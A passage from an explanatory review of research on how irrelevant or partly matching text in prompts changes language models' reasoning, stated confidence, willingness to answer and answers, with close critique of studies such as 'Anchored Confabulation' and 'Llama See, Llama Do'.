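The models mostly shortened the reasoning that came after their first candidate answer, where they can double-check their work. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, solved problems from the MATH-500 benchmark after text from Shakespeare, it used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer for the rest of its reasoning.

#### Holding the reasoning fixed

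Comparing whole runs can't show why a model checks less, because everything it writes affects what it writes next. A run with Shakespeare in the prompt might end early because the text makes the model less likely to check the same reasoning, or because the model happened to take an approach with less to check.

Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had already written, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from the same point under different prompts. The share of continuations that ended the reasoning within the next 64 tokens was 21% with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The share containing the word "But" fell from 46% with no added text to 20% with 16,000 tokens.

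They measured verbal confidence the same way. They inserted a request where they had cut the trace, asking the model to rate the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain".

| Prompt under which the model wrote the trace | No added text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Unrelated earlier turn |
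|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an unrelated turn | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

In every row, the model was least confident when the prompt contained no added text. Each row uses the same traces with and without added text, so better reasoning or more accurate answers can't explain the higher ratings when text was added.

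Comparing whole runs would have hidden part of this effect. The model rated ordinary traces "Almost certain" 62.0% of the time and traces written and rated after Shakespeare 85.4% of the time, so that comparison would have shown a rise of roughly 23 points. But the second set of traces seems to give the model less reason for confidence, since it rated them "Almost certain" only 41.2% of the time without added text. For those traces, adding Shakespeare raised the share by 44 points.

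Mismatch between a trace and its new prompt is unlikely to be the main reason the ratings changed. The Shakespeare prompt raised confidence both for traces written without Shakespeare, which didn't match it, and for traces written after Shakespeare, which did.

#### How large is the change?

The model's stated chance of being right moved in a consistent direction but only slightly, and the percentages make the change look larger than it is. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, which stand for an 80–90% and a 90–100% chance of being right. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99, it typically chose 98 or 99. For traces written without added text, adding 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of 99s from 85.9% to 90.4%.

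They also asked for ratings halfway through the traces, when the model had more reason to be unsure. For traces written without added text, adding Shakespeare text raised the share of top ratings from 38.0% to 57.8%. They didn't measure calibration, so the higher ratings could be more accurate than the lower ones. The confidence test covered only one model and one set of mathematics problems.

Less checking explains only part of the loss of accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to traces that Gemma 4 31B had written with Shakespeare in the prompt, and its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed Shakespeare from the prompt, keeping the same traces and instruction, accuracy reached 71.8%. The Shakespeare text therefore seems to make checks less effective as well as less common.

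### Length, format or meaning?

Unrelated text can raise a model's verbal confidence. For traces that Qwen3-32B wrote without added text, 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of top ratings by 6 points, and 16,000 tokens raised it by 28. The label and type of text were the same in both cases, so the additional 22 points most likely come from length. An unrelated earlier turn added 16 points, but it changed both length and format, so the contribution of each is unclear. Liu and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages raised stated confidence when they appeared alongside a good passage.

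Shakespeare is still meaningful English, and it is unknown whether pseudo-words would raise confidence in the same way. The topic of the added text seems to matter little for how long a model reasons. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,055 reasoning tokens per olympiad problem, compared with 11,876 after Shakespeare.

The closest test with pseudo-words, in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the probability that smaller open models gave to the right option in multiple-choice questions. Adding about 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words lowered this probability by an average of 4.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.1 points for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B. A model's confidence in a wrong option can rise while the probability of the right one falls, so these results don't show how confident the models were in the answers they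 preferred.

The loss of confidence with distractors probably depends on their meaning. Adding Shakespeare led to fewer instances of "wait" and "but", which suggests that a large amount of text isn't enough to make a model hesitate. Lee and colleagues found that entropy rose as they added distractors, and that reasoning got longer as the added text became more similar to the question. These results come from different models and measures, so the comparison is suggestive, not conclusive.

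Accuracy also depends on content when the amount of text is roughly the same. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Llama 2 answered 58.6% of questions correctly with 14 random passages but only 41.2% with 14 distractors. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced this gap almost exactly with the original prompt. But they tested their improved prompts only with random passages, so the gap might be smaller without the original prompt's restrictions on output.

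## Do partly matching facts produce more confident errors?

Partly matching context can supply one of the facts a question requires and leave the others to the model's memory. For example, answering "What is the founding year of the college from which Abraham Lincoln's eldest son graduated?" requires identifying the son (Robert Todd Lincoln), then his college (Harvard), then the college's founding year (1636).

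In an invented example, the prompt confirms only the first step, that the eldest son was Robert. Without that fact, the model gives Robert a probability of 60%. If it picks Robert, it wrongly favors Yale (founded in 1701) over Harvard as his college, by 70% to 30%. If it picks another son, it spreads its guesses evenly over four other years.

| Answer | No fact in the prompt | First step confirmed |
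|---|---|---|
| 1701 (wrong) | 42% | 70% |
| 1636 (right) | 18% | 30% |
| Four other years | 10% each | 0% |

The entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.88 bits. A true and relevant fact has made the model more confident in a wrong answer, because it removes the uncertainty about the son without correcting the mistake about the college. The error is still parametric, since 1701 was already the most likely answer before the fact was added.

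But 1701 and 1636 both become two-thirds more likely, so the right answer gains in the same proportion as the wrong one. Over many questions, confirming a first step could therefore raise confidence in both right and wrong answers. To show that partial facts favor errors in particular, researchers have to measure the two increases separately.

### Answering when the passages fall short

An early study of this kind of context, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), tested three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters (Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML) on questions with and without an answer in the accompanying text. Its unanswerable questions from MuSiQue resemble the Lincoln example because the text supports some of the steps and, for each missing step, contains a paragraph on a similar topic.

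The models rarely declined unanswerable questions. Slobodkin and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. On MuSiQue, the models scored 8.2, 6.8 and 17.1 out of 100. When the prompt also said what to reply if a question was unanswerable, the scores rose to 74.7, 67.3 and 54.1. Some of this gain may come from the models declining more questions overall, whether answerable or not, since a model that declined every MuSiQue question would score 57.

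The models' activations contained information about whether a question was answerable that their answers didn't reflect. With the ordinary prompt, a simple classifier that read the last layer at the first answer token reached an F1 of 75.5–78.3 on MuSiQue. Erasing this information from Flan-UL2's activations on SQuAD lowered its F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model used it. The models therefore seem to have partly detected the missing evidence but answered anyway.

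In this study's title, "over-confident" means answering instead of declining. The researchers didn't compare a confidence score with and without passages, so their results, like the abstention rates of Joren and colleagues, can't distinguish higher confidence from a lower threshold for answering. Later work nevertheless cites the study as showing that models express higher confidence when they have insufficient passages.

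### Adding one true fact at a time

In *Anchored Confabulation*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, Ashish Lathkar claims more specifically that confirming one step of a multi-step question makes a model's errors more confident, and that confirming further steps reverses the effect. The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 160 three-step questions from MuSiQue. Each prompt contained five retrieved passages and the correct answers to none, one, two or all three steps.

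Lathkar calculated how well the confidence score predicted that a stronger retrieval system, GraphRAG, would do better on the question. The score is based on the hedging phrases and names in the model's answer. GraphRAG extracts entities and relations from documents and follows the links between them, and its answer counts as better if it has more word overlap with the reference answer. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means the model tended to sound more confident on questions where better retrieval would have helped.

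The table gives this AUROC for the main experiment and its variations.

| Model | Steps | Passages | Questions | No facts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | Yes | 160 | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | No | 160 | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | Yes | 160 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | Yes | 160 | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
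| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | Yes | 264 | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.587 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | Yes | 76 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.486 |

In the first row, one fact raises the score from 0.613 to 0.656, and more facts lower it. Without passages, one fact lowers the score. Lathkar concludes that the effect requires both the fact, which gives the model a starting point, and the passages, which make the steps it invents seem plausible.

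No other row shows a rise with one fact. Haiku peaks at two, which Lathkar attributes to weaker models needing more facts before they commit to an answer. But if the scores differed only by chance, the highest of the four would be at one or two facts half the time, so a peak in the middle isn't strong evidence.

Lathkar also reports that more capable models show a stronger link between confidence and the need for better retrieval. In a separate comparison without added facts, the AUROC was 0.582 for Haiku, 0.702 for Sonnet and 0.731 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Llama, the rank correlation between AUROC and a public capability rating was 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.037. That p-value appears to come from an approximation that works poorly for five data points, and counting all 120 possible orderings gives a p-value of 0.083.

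### What the score leaves out

The preprint describes its result as a rise in the rate of confident wrong answers, but an AUROC isn't a rate, and the label behind this one doesn't say whether an answer is wrong. If both retrieval systems fail equally badly on a question, it goes into the same group as questions that the ordinary system answered well. This probably happened often, because the ordinary system's average word overlap with the reference answers was only 0.083 across the 500 MuSiQue questions in the wider study. (Word overlap also penalizes long answers that are correct, so a low value doesn't prove that most answers were wrong.)

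The labels also stay fixed as facts are added, although the answers change. For Sonnet, GraphRAG did better on 99 questions and didn't on 61. Suppose one added fact lets the model answer 40 of the 99 correctly, and it stops hedging on them. The AUROC would rise even though the model makes fewer errors and is no more confident in the ones that remain.

A different problem with the three-fact condition is that the prompt contains the final answer, because the last step of a three-step question has the same answer as the whole question. If the model repeats it, nearly all its answers will be right and similarly confident, and the AUROC will be close to 0.5. That result would show that the model can use an answer it has been given, but little about how partial evidence affects errors.

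An AUROC can rise while confidence falls. In another of Lathkar's tests, adding passages lowered Sonnet's average confidence score from 0.88 to 0.61 on questions where GraphRAG did better, and from 0.87 to 0.52 on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.702 because confidence fell further in the second group.

Average confidence shows the effect of the first fact more clearly. On a fuller confidence measure, Sonnet's average rose from 0.803 to 0.825 on questions where GraphRAG did better and from 0.773 to 0.798 on the others. The fact made the model sound slightly surer in both groups, as we would expect from the Lincoln example. The increase was no larger on the questions that needed better retrieval.

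### Is the rise larger than chance?

An AUROC from 160 questions is imprecise. A standard formula estimates its standard error from the AUROC $A$ and the sizes of the two groups, $m$ and $n$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With $A = 0.656$, $m = 99$ and $n = 61$, the standard error is 0.043, the same size as the claimed rise. The standard error for the score without facts is 0.045.

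The reported p-values compare each AUROC with 0.5, so they indicate that 0.613 and 0.656 are both probably above chance, but not that the two scores differ from each other. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, their difference would have a standard error of 0.062, and a rise of 0.043 could easily be due to chance.

Because both conditions used the same questions, a paired test would be more sensitive. An unusual set of questions would tend to shift both AUROCs in the same direction, so taking their difference would cancel part of that error. To run one, you could draw 160 questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, calculate both AUROCs and record the difference. Repeating this thousands of times would show how much the difference varies by chance.

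Pairing helps more when the two scores are more closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the standard error of the difference would be 0.044, still about as large as the rise. The correlation would have to be about 0.88 for the rise to be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation that high is possible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published averages.

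#### A second measure on the same answers

Lathkar rescored the saved answers with the fuller measure, which includes the original hedges and names as well as signs of struggling, unusual length and coverage of the question's entities. This reversed the direction of the result for both Claude models.

| Model | Confidence measure | No facts | One fact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Hedges and names | 0.613 | 0.656 | +0.043 |
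| Sonnet | Fuller measure | 0.616 | 0.589 | −0.027 |
| Haiku | Hedges and names | 0.570 | 0.526 | −0.044 |
| Haiku | Fuller measure | 0.614 | 0.662 | +0.048 |

The preprint counts three of these four combinations as support, but only by including Haiku's peak at two facts. With one fact, the score rises in two combinations and falls in the other two, and the average change is 0.005.

Results also vary between runs. Sonnet's AUROC without added facts is 0.702 in the main analysis and 0.616 in the fact-adding experiment, apparently with the same questions, passages and fuller measure. That gap is twice the size of the claimed rise. On 200 different three-step questions from MuSiQue's training set, the AUROC was 0.531, which isn't significantly above chance. Lathkar blames the very short reference answers in that set, which make the labels noisier. This may be true, but the original result still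 hasn't been replicated on new questions.

### A threshold of one-third

*Anchored Confabulation* also proposes a rule for how many facts produce the most confident errors. For a question with $n$ steps, the number is

$$k^*(n) = \lfloor n/3 \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so the rule gives zero facts for two-step questions, one for three- and four-step questions, and two for six-step questions. The idea is that confirming about a third of the chain gives the model enough to build on but too little to correct it.

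Lathkar introduced the rule to explain the contrast between two-step and three-step questions, so those results can't also confirm it. Another rule, $n-2$, would fit them equally well and put the six-step peak at four facts. Lathkar's rule also gives the same number for every model, so it can't explain Haiku's peak at two facts without another assumption.

Four-step questions provide a better test, and the rule fails it. The main text reports a weaker spike with one fact, but the appendix reports a fall from 0.672 to 0.649. With only 76 questions, a small rise could have gone undetected, but the preprint's own formula predicts a spike 95% as large as the one for three-step questions. The formula makes the spike proportional to $r(1-r)^2$, where $r$ is the confirmed share of the chain, which gives 0.148 for one step in three and 0.141 for one step in four.

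The rule also implies that a system searching repeatedly should become more prone to confident errors after its first search, when it has found one link in the chain. Lathkar tested this with GPT-4o on the same 160 questions. The AUROC was 0.575 before the extra searches, 0.557 after one and 0.472 after three, with no spike. Lathkar suggests GPT-4o may be less susceptible than Sonnet, but didn't report the same test on Sonnet.

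### Asking the model for humility

Lathkar tried to reduce confident errors by telling the model how many of the facts it had been given and asking it to express genuine uncertainty about the rest. The preprint reports that this cut the AUROC with one fact from 0.656 to 0.538, but it compares Sonnet without the instruction to GPT-4o with it. The drop therefore combines the effect of the instruction with the difference between the models.

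In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC with one fact was 0.564 on the same kind of confidence score. The humility prompt lowered it by 0.026, which is less than the standard error and less than the 0.05 change Lathkar had set in advance as the threshold for success.

Even that small drop could be a change in style, because the prompt asks for the kind of hedging that the score counts.

When Lathkar asked GPT-4o to rate its own confidence out of five, the AUROC with one fact was 0.684, compared with 0.564 when confidence was judged from its wording. The model therefore tended to state higher confidence on questions where better retrieval would have helped, though this tendency was weaker in its wording. This is a reason to measure stated confidence directly, but a single value with one fact can't show whether the fact increased the model's confidence.

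### What survives of the claim

On the original 160 questions, Sonnet tended to sound more confident where better retrieval would have helped. This held for both confidence measures but didn't replicate on the training questions. The additional rise with one fact remains a hypothesis, because it is about as large as the standard error and reverses under the second measure.

Agreement between samples offers some further support. Lathkar drew three answers per question from GPT-4o and measured their word overlap. Adding one fact raised the average overlap by 0.027 (p = 0.069) on questions where GraphRAG did better, compared with 0.003 on the others. This measure reflects whether the model settles on one answer, which a count of hedging phrases does not. But the test still uses the same labels, so the more consistent answers could include some that the fact had made right.

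A better experiment would grade every answer again after each added fact and report the share of all answers that are both wrong and confident, since that is what the claim is about. It should also compare a fact that belongs to the question with an equally long true fact that doesn't, to separate the effect of a partial match from that of any added sentence.

### Adding context round by round

*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also seems at first to support this idea. The researchers took questions from TruthfulQA and added one snippet of text in each of 15 rounds, using GPT-4o to write a relevant and an irrelevant series of snippets for each question. They tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that relevant context produces self-consistent, "high-confidence" hallucinations.

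With relevant snippets, Llama 3.2 1B's reported hallucination rate rose from 78% in the first round to 90% in the last. With irrelevant snippets, every model's rate reached 100% by the fifth round.

But Wei and colleagues inferred the models' confidence in their answers from changes in hidden states and attention, rather than measuring it. The relevant snippets also included some subtly false statements, so the experiment is partly a test of false context.

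The scores show signs of a fault. From the seventh round on, the average similarity between answers and references is 0.8228 for all six models with relevant snippets, and 0.8119 for all six with irrelevant ones. Six models are very unlikely to match to four decimal places. Perhaps the scoring program received the prompt along with the answer and cut off the text at a maximum length. By the seventh round, it would then have been scoring only the snippets, which were the same for every model. If the hallucination detector received the same text, the hallucination rates would also partly reflect the snippets.

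Other numbers are suspicious. The results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B are identical on all ten output measures in rounds 7 and 15. Every model's hallucination rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the researchers used 50 questions, although TruthfulQA has 817.

Wei and colleagues describe "attention locking" as the point where the divergence between attention with and without the snippets levels off at about 0.69, which is close to the measure's maximum of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. To compare prompts of different lengths, they filled the missing positions in the shorter one with values close to zero. As the prompt grows, more of the attention falls on positions that the original prompt didn't have, so the divergence approaches its maximum whether or not the model has fixed on a wrong answer. The study therefore adds little evidence about confident errors.

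### Partial evidence against neutral text

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) make a better-controlled comparison. They took difficult multi-step questions that each of four open models had answered wrongly without evidence, then gave the models either partial evidence or neutral text. The partial evidence came from documents that human annotators had marked as useful but that didn't contain the answer. The neutral text came from other documents, most of them probably on the same topic. Both were about the same length, so length can't explain the difference in their effects.

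The table shows how often the models gave a single answer and how often they declined to answer, as percentages of all responses. The remaining responses either gave no single answer or were unfinished.

| Model | Answered: neutral | Answered: partial | Declined: neutral | Declined: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 44.1 | 63.1 | 41.8 | 27.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 98.6 | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
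| Gemma-4-31B | 41.8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.0 | 77.8 | 31.9 | 21.2 |

Three of the models answered noticeably more often with partial evidence, and Nemotron almost always answered either way. Partly matching facts can therefore make models more likely to answer than other text of the same length. But these answer rates count both right and wrong answers, and the partial evidence sometimes let a model infer the right one. Like other abstention rates, they are only indirect evidence about confidence.

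Most of the prompts also included the model's earlier wrong answer, presented as a guess, a firm answer or a user's claim. The models repeated that answer less often with partial evidence than with neutral text, the opposite of what we would expect if a partial fact simply strengthened the earlier answer. When the answer was presented as a guess, the models repeated it in 58.6% of their committed answers with neutral text and 29.5% with partial evidence. When it was presented as a firm answer, the figures were 81.8% and 53.2%.

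However, some of the models that abandoned their earlier errors may have replaced them with new ones. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) examined, when an error survived a repeated question, evidence corrected it only if the evidence contained the answer.

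## How does in-context learning carry irrelevant words into an answer?

Irrelevant text in a prompt can add words to a model's answer. Researchers have proposed three ways this could happen. Any word in the prompt may become more likely to appear in the answer. A wrong answer may become more likely the more the prompt repeats it, mainly when the model doesn't know the right one. Or the model may use the prompt to derive a wrong answer that the prompt never mentions.

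### Words that become likelier because they appeared

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first mechanism contextual entrainment. In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of" when it sees that sentence on its own. If "Japan is in Asia" comes first, the model's most probable next word is "Asia". Adding a sentence about yellow bananas instead makes "yellow" more likely, and adding the random word "Promotion" makes that word more likely.

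The test covered 15 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries and the colors of fruit. The added text, placed before each incomplete sentence, was a true fact of the same kind about something else, a true fact of a different kind, or one random word. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average logits and probabilities for the right answer and for the word from the added text, without and with that text.

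| Added text | Logit of its word | Probability of its word | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The logit rises by 4 to 5 in every row, and the probability increases by a factor of about 6 to 30. But most of these words had such low probabilities to begin with that they remain unlikely. Entrainment should therefore cause errors mainly when the added word was already a plausible answer, as "Asia" was for Greece.

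Related facts also made the right answer more likely, perhaps by clarifying the question. Llama completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian was added before it. The form of the added facts may matter more than their topic, since on questions about countries' languages, unrelated facts raised the probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%, as much as related facts did, while random words lowered it to 18%.

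False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. After "Japan is in Africa", the logit for "Africa" as Greece's continent rose more than the logit for "Asia" did after the true statement that Japan is in Asia, and it ended higher. Neither statement mentions Greece, so neither contradicts the model's memory of which continent Greece is in. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment occurs regardless of what the context means, but that the meaning affects how strong it is. They don't explain why false statements strengthen it.

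#### One boost, two effects on confidence

Entrainment can make a model more or less confident, depending on the boosted word's initial probability. In the invented Lincoln distribution, 1809 leads, 1843 has a probability of 10%, and the entropy is 1.16 bits. Suppose a passage mentions 1843 and adds 4 to its logit. Its probability rises to 86% and the entropy falls to 0.70 bits, so the model is now wrong and more confident.

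Suppose the passage is about the Nile, and "Nile" starts with a logit of 3, which gives it a probability of less than 0.1%. Adding 5 to the logit raises the probability to about 9%. The most likely answer is still 1809, but the entropy rises to 1.48 bits. A similar boost lowers confidence here because it makes another answer more likely without making it the most likely one.

These are predictions from the arithmetic. Niu and colleagues measured the logits and probabilities of particular next tokens but didn't report entropy or confidence in a full answer.

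*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* comes closer to full answers by scoring whole sentences in 26 models by their average log-probability per token. If the prompt contains "Paris is part of France", that sentence becomes more likely as a reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?" The same happens with false sentences about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". However, a sentence can become much more likely without becoming the model's answer, and scoring a few chosen sentences doesn't show how the rest of the probability is distributed.

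#### Larger models copy random words more

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with model size. They fitted a power law to the logit boost $E$ in models with $N$ parameters:

$$E(N) = a N^b$$

For random words, $b$ was 0.22 in the Cerebras-GPT family, so a model ten times larger gives them a boost about 1.65 times as large. The measured boost rose from 0.82 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 1.97 in the largest (13 billion). For related facts, $b$ was −0.13, so larger models were less affected. The Pythia family showed the same two trends.

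The numbers from Niu and colleagues fit this pattern, although the team reported no difference in its findings between larger and smaller models. From Llama 2 7B to 13B, the boost rose from 1.89 to 3.91 for random words and from 3.05 to 3.84 for unrelated facts, but fell from 4.10 to 3.63 for related ones. Two models are a weak test, and all these models are old and small compared with the strongest ones of late 2026. Still, there is little reason to assume size alone removes the effect of meaningless text.

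#### Switching off the responsible heads

To find the attention heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch that could set its output to zero, a form of ablation. An optimization procedure then learned which heads to switch off. Its objective favored a wider gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting word, and penalized switching off many heads. The procedure selected between 30 and 110 heads, depending on the kind of fact.

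For capital cities it selected 36 heads. The table shows what happened on test prompts that the search hadn't used.

| Measure | Heads on, no added text | Heads on, added text | Heads off, no added text | Heads off, added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

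The wider gap is weak evidence on its own because the search was designed to produce it. Stronger evidence is that added text raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 with the heads on but by only 0.14 with them off. Without added text, switching off the heads barely changed the right answer's logit. The effect therefore seems to depend on these heads. But with added text and the heads off, the gap was 13.20, wider than the 10.76 in the intact model without added text, so switching off the heads did more than undo the distraction.

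Whether it harms the model's other abilities depends on how answers are scored. Niu and colleagues mainly counted an answer as right if it ranked among the top three or top ten tokens, and by that measure the losses in arithmetic, spelling and translation were small. When only the top token counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37% to 60.3%. The researchers consider this stricter score unreliable because some questions have several good answers. But greedy decoding outputs the top token, so these changes would affect what users see.

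Repeated searches also find different sets of heads. Five searches on capital cities each selected 60 to 96 heads, and any two of these sets shared 32–55% of their combined members, compared with about 3–5% expected by chance. Some heads may be able to replace others. If so, it would be misleading to treat any one set as the complete mechanism.

Niu and colleagues also concluded that the heads are specific to each kind of fact, but later work suggests that much of the mechanism is shared. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched the same model for heads on 19 kinds of relation and measured how much of the gap lost to a distractor each set of 80 heads restored. A set found on a mixture of relations restored 146% on average, compared with 140% for sets tailored to each relation. Heads that the searches rarely selected restored only 8%. The kind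 of fact still matters, because a set found on one relation worked best on that same relation.

Values over 100% again mean that the intervention overshoots. Zheng and Shi also left out prompts where the distractor narrowed the gap by less than 0.5 logits or where the model didn't prefer the right answer to begin with. These were about a quarter of their test prompts, so the restoration figures apply only to cases of clear distraction.

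Entrainment heads also appear to differ from the heads that *The Intrusion Pathway* linked to weaker recall. In the same model, 17 of the top 20 heads linked to weaker recall were in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. The two sets also had no heads in common, but this is weaker evidence, since two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average.

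### A wrong answer that the prompt repeats

A prompt can also repeat a wrong answer to the question itself. For example, it could say many times that Lincoln was born in 1822 before asking when he was born. Yadkori and colleagues (2024) found in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* that a repeated wrong answer gains much more probability when the model didn't know the right answer. A model may give varied answers because it doesn't know the right one or because the question has more than one, and this effect helps to tell the two cases apart.

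They explain the difference with a simplified model of attention, in which the knowledge in the weights competes with the copies in the prompt. The arithmetic below is a bare-bones illustration of that competition, not their derivation. Attention divides a fixed total among its sources. If each copy of the wrong answer has a weight of 1 and the stored knowledge has a weight of $K$, then after $n$ copies the wrong answer's share is

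$$w = \frac{n}{n + K}$$

A large $K$ represents firm knowledge. This is effectively the earlier mixture model with a weight $w$ that depends on both the prompt and what the model knows.

In this invented example, $K$ is 1,000 for a question the model can answer, and its memory holds only the right answer. For a question it can't answer, $K$ is 5 and its memory holds four equally weighted guesses, none of which is the repeated answer. The table shows both curves.

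| Copies | Known: probability of the repeated answer | Known: entropy (bits) | Unknown: probability of the repeated answer | Unknown: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 17% | 2.32 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.08 | 67% | 1.58 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.44 | 95% | 0.37 |

If the model has learned the correct answer, that answer remains the most probable even after 100 copies of a wrong one, though with less confidence. If it hasn't, the first copy raises the entropy by adding a fifth candidate, and further copies lower it by concentrating probability on the repeated answer. One mention and many of the same wrong answer could therefore push confidence in opposite directions, which an experiment that used only one number of repetitions would miss.

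Repetition may also work because the model treats each copy as further evidence, as a person might after hearing the same claim from several witnesses. An experiment could test this by attributing the copies to one source repeating itself in one prompt and to several independent sources in another. If only the number of copies matters, the two prompts should have the same effect.

#### Does knowledge protect a model?

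Later experiments with a single false statement fit the idea that false context affects a model less when it has learned the relevant fact well. One condition in *Better and Worse with Scale* put a wrong answer, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich," directly before the question. This raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model but only by 2.30 in the largest. The larger models also gave the right answer a higher logit without context, which suggests that they had learned the facts better.

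But larger models differ in many ways besides knowledge, and the researchers didn't repeat the false statement or separate known from unknown questions. A cleaner test would sort one model's questions by whether it knows the answers, perhaps with the six-answer check from *HACK*, and compare how fast the curves rise in the two groups. The experiment also measured logits, so a smaller boost means that the false answer gains less, but it doesn't show how confident the model is in its final answer.

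### A wrong answer that isn't in the prompt

Copying can't explain every case. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3 8B complete "The original language of A Secret was", and it answered "French". When they put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." in front, it answered "Japanese", although neither "Japan" nor "Japanese" appears in the prompt.

One proposed explanation is class-based generalization, in which the question determines the class of the answer, and that class determines which features of an entity in the added text the model uses. For example, a question may ask for a language while the added text mentions Honda, which the model associates with features such as a country (Japan) and a year (1972). A country can indicate a language but a year can't, so the model selects Japan and combines it with "language" to get "Japanese".

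If this is right, changing either the added sentence or the question should change the answer predictably. For another work, *A Hunting Accident*, the model answered "English" without added text, "Japanese" after a sentence about a Toyota, and "Italian" after one about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli. When asked for a continent instead, it answered "Asia" after a sentence about the Indo-Greek Kingdom and "Europe" after one about Switzerland.

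#### Testing it on 106 million prompts

Cheng and colleagues paired each of about 27,600 questions, covering 39 kinds of fact, with 3,900 unrelated statements, which gave about 106 million prompts. Their main tests used the base versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. As in the tests with pseudo-words, average accuracy stayed fairly stable even though many answers changed. The added statements lowered Llama's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed its top answer in 38.3% of cases.

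Their results also let us check whether a model that knows the correct answer is less likely to be swayed by an unrelated statement. The table, calculated from their breakdown of right and wrong answers, shows how often such a statement changed the model's answer.

| Model | Right answer without the statement | Wrong answer without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 63% |
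| Pythia 6.9B | 27% | 70% |

Wrong answers were at least twice as likely to change as right ones. This fits what Yadkori and colleagues found, although without context a model may guess the right answer by luck or give a wrong one it has firmly learned. The difference also suggests that many changes replace one wrong answer with another.

To find answers that came from the added text, Cheng and colleagues looked for tokens that were in the model's top three with the added text but not in its top ten without it. Such a token was the top answer in about a quarter of Llama's prompts. They examined 500 of these tokens by hand. They could trace 81.6% to a feature of the added text, 84.4% belonged to the class the question asked for, and 71% met both criteria.

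The 71% is close to the 69% we would expect if the two properties were independent (0.816 × 0.844), so it is weaker evidence for their hypothesis than they suggest. The figures show that both the text and the question influence the answers, but not that the model uses the class to select a feature. The hypothesis also covers direct copying, such as answering "French" after a sentence that mentions French, so entrainment could account for some of the 71%. The models could also output only tokens beginning with a capital letter, which favors names of places and languages over other replies.

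#### Following the context through the network

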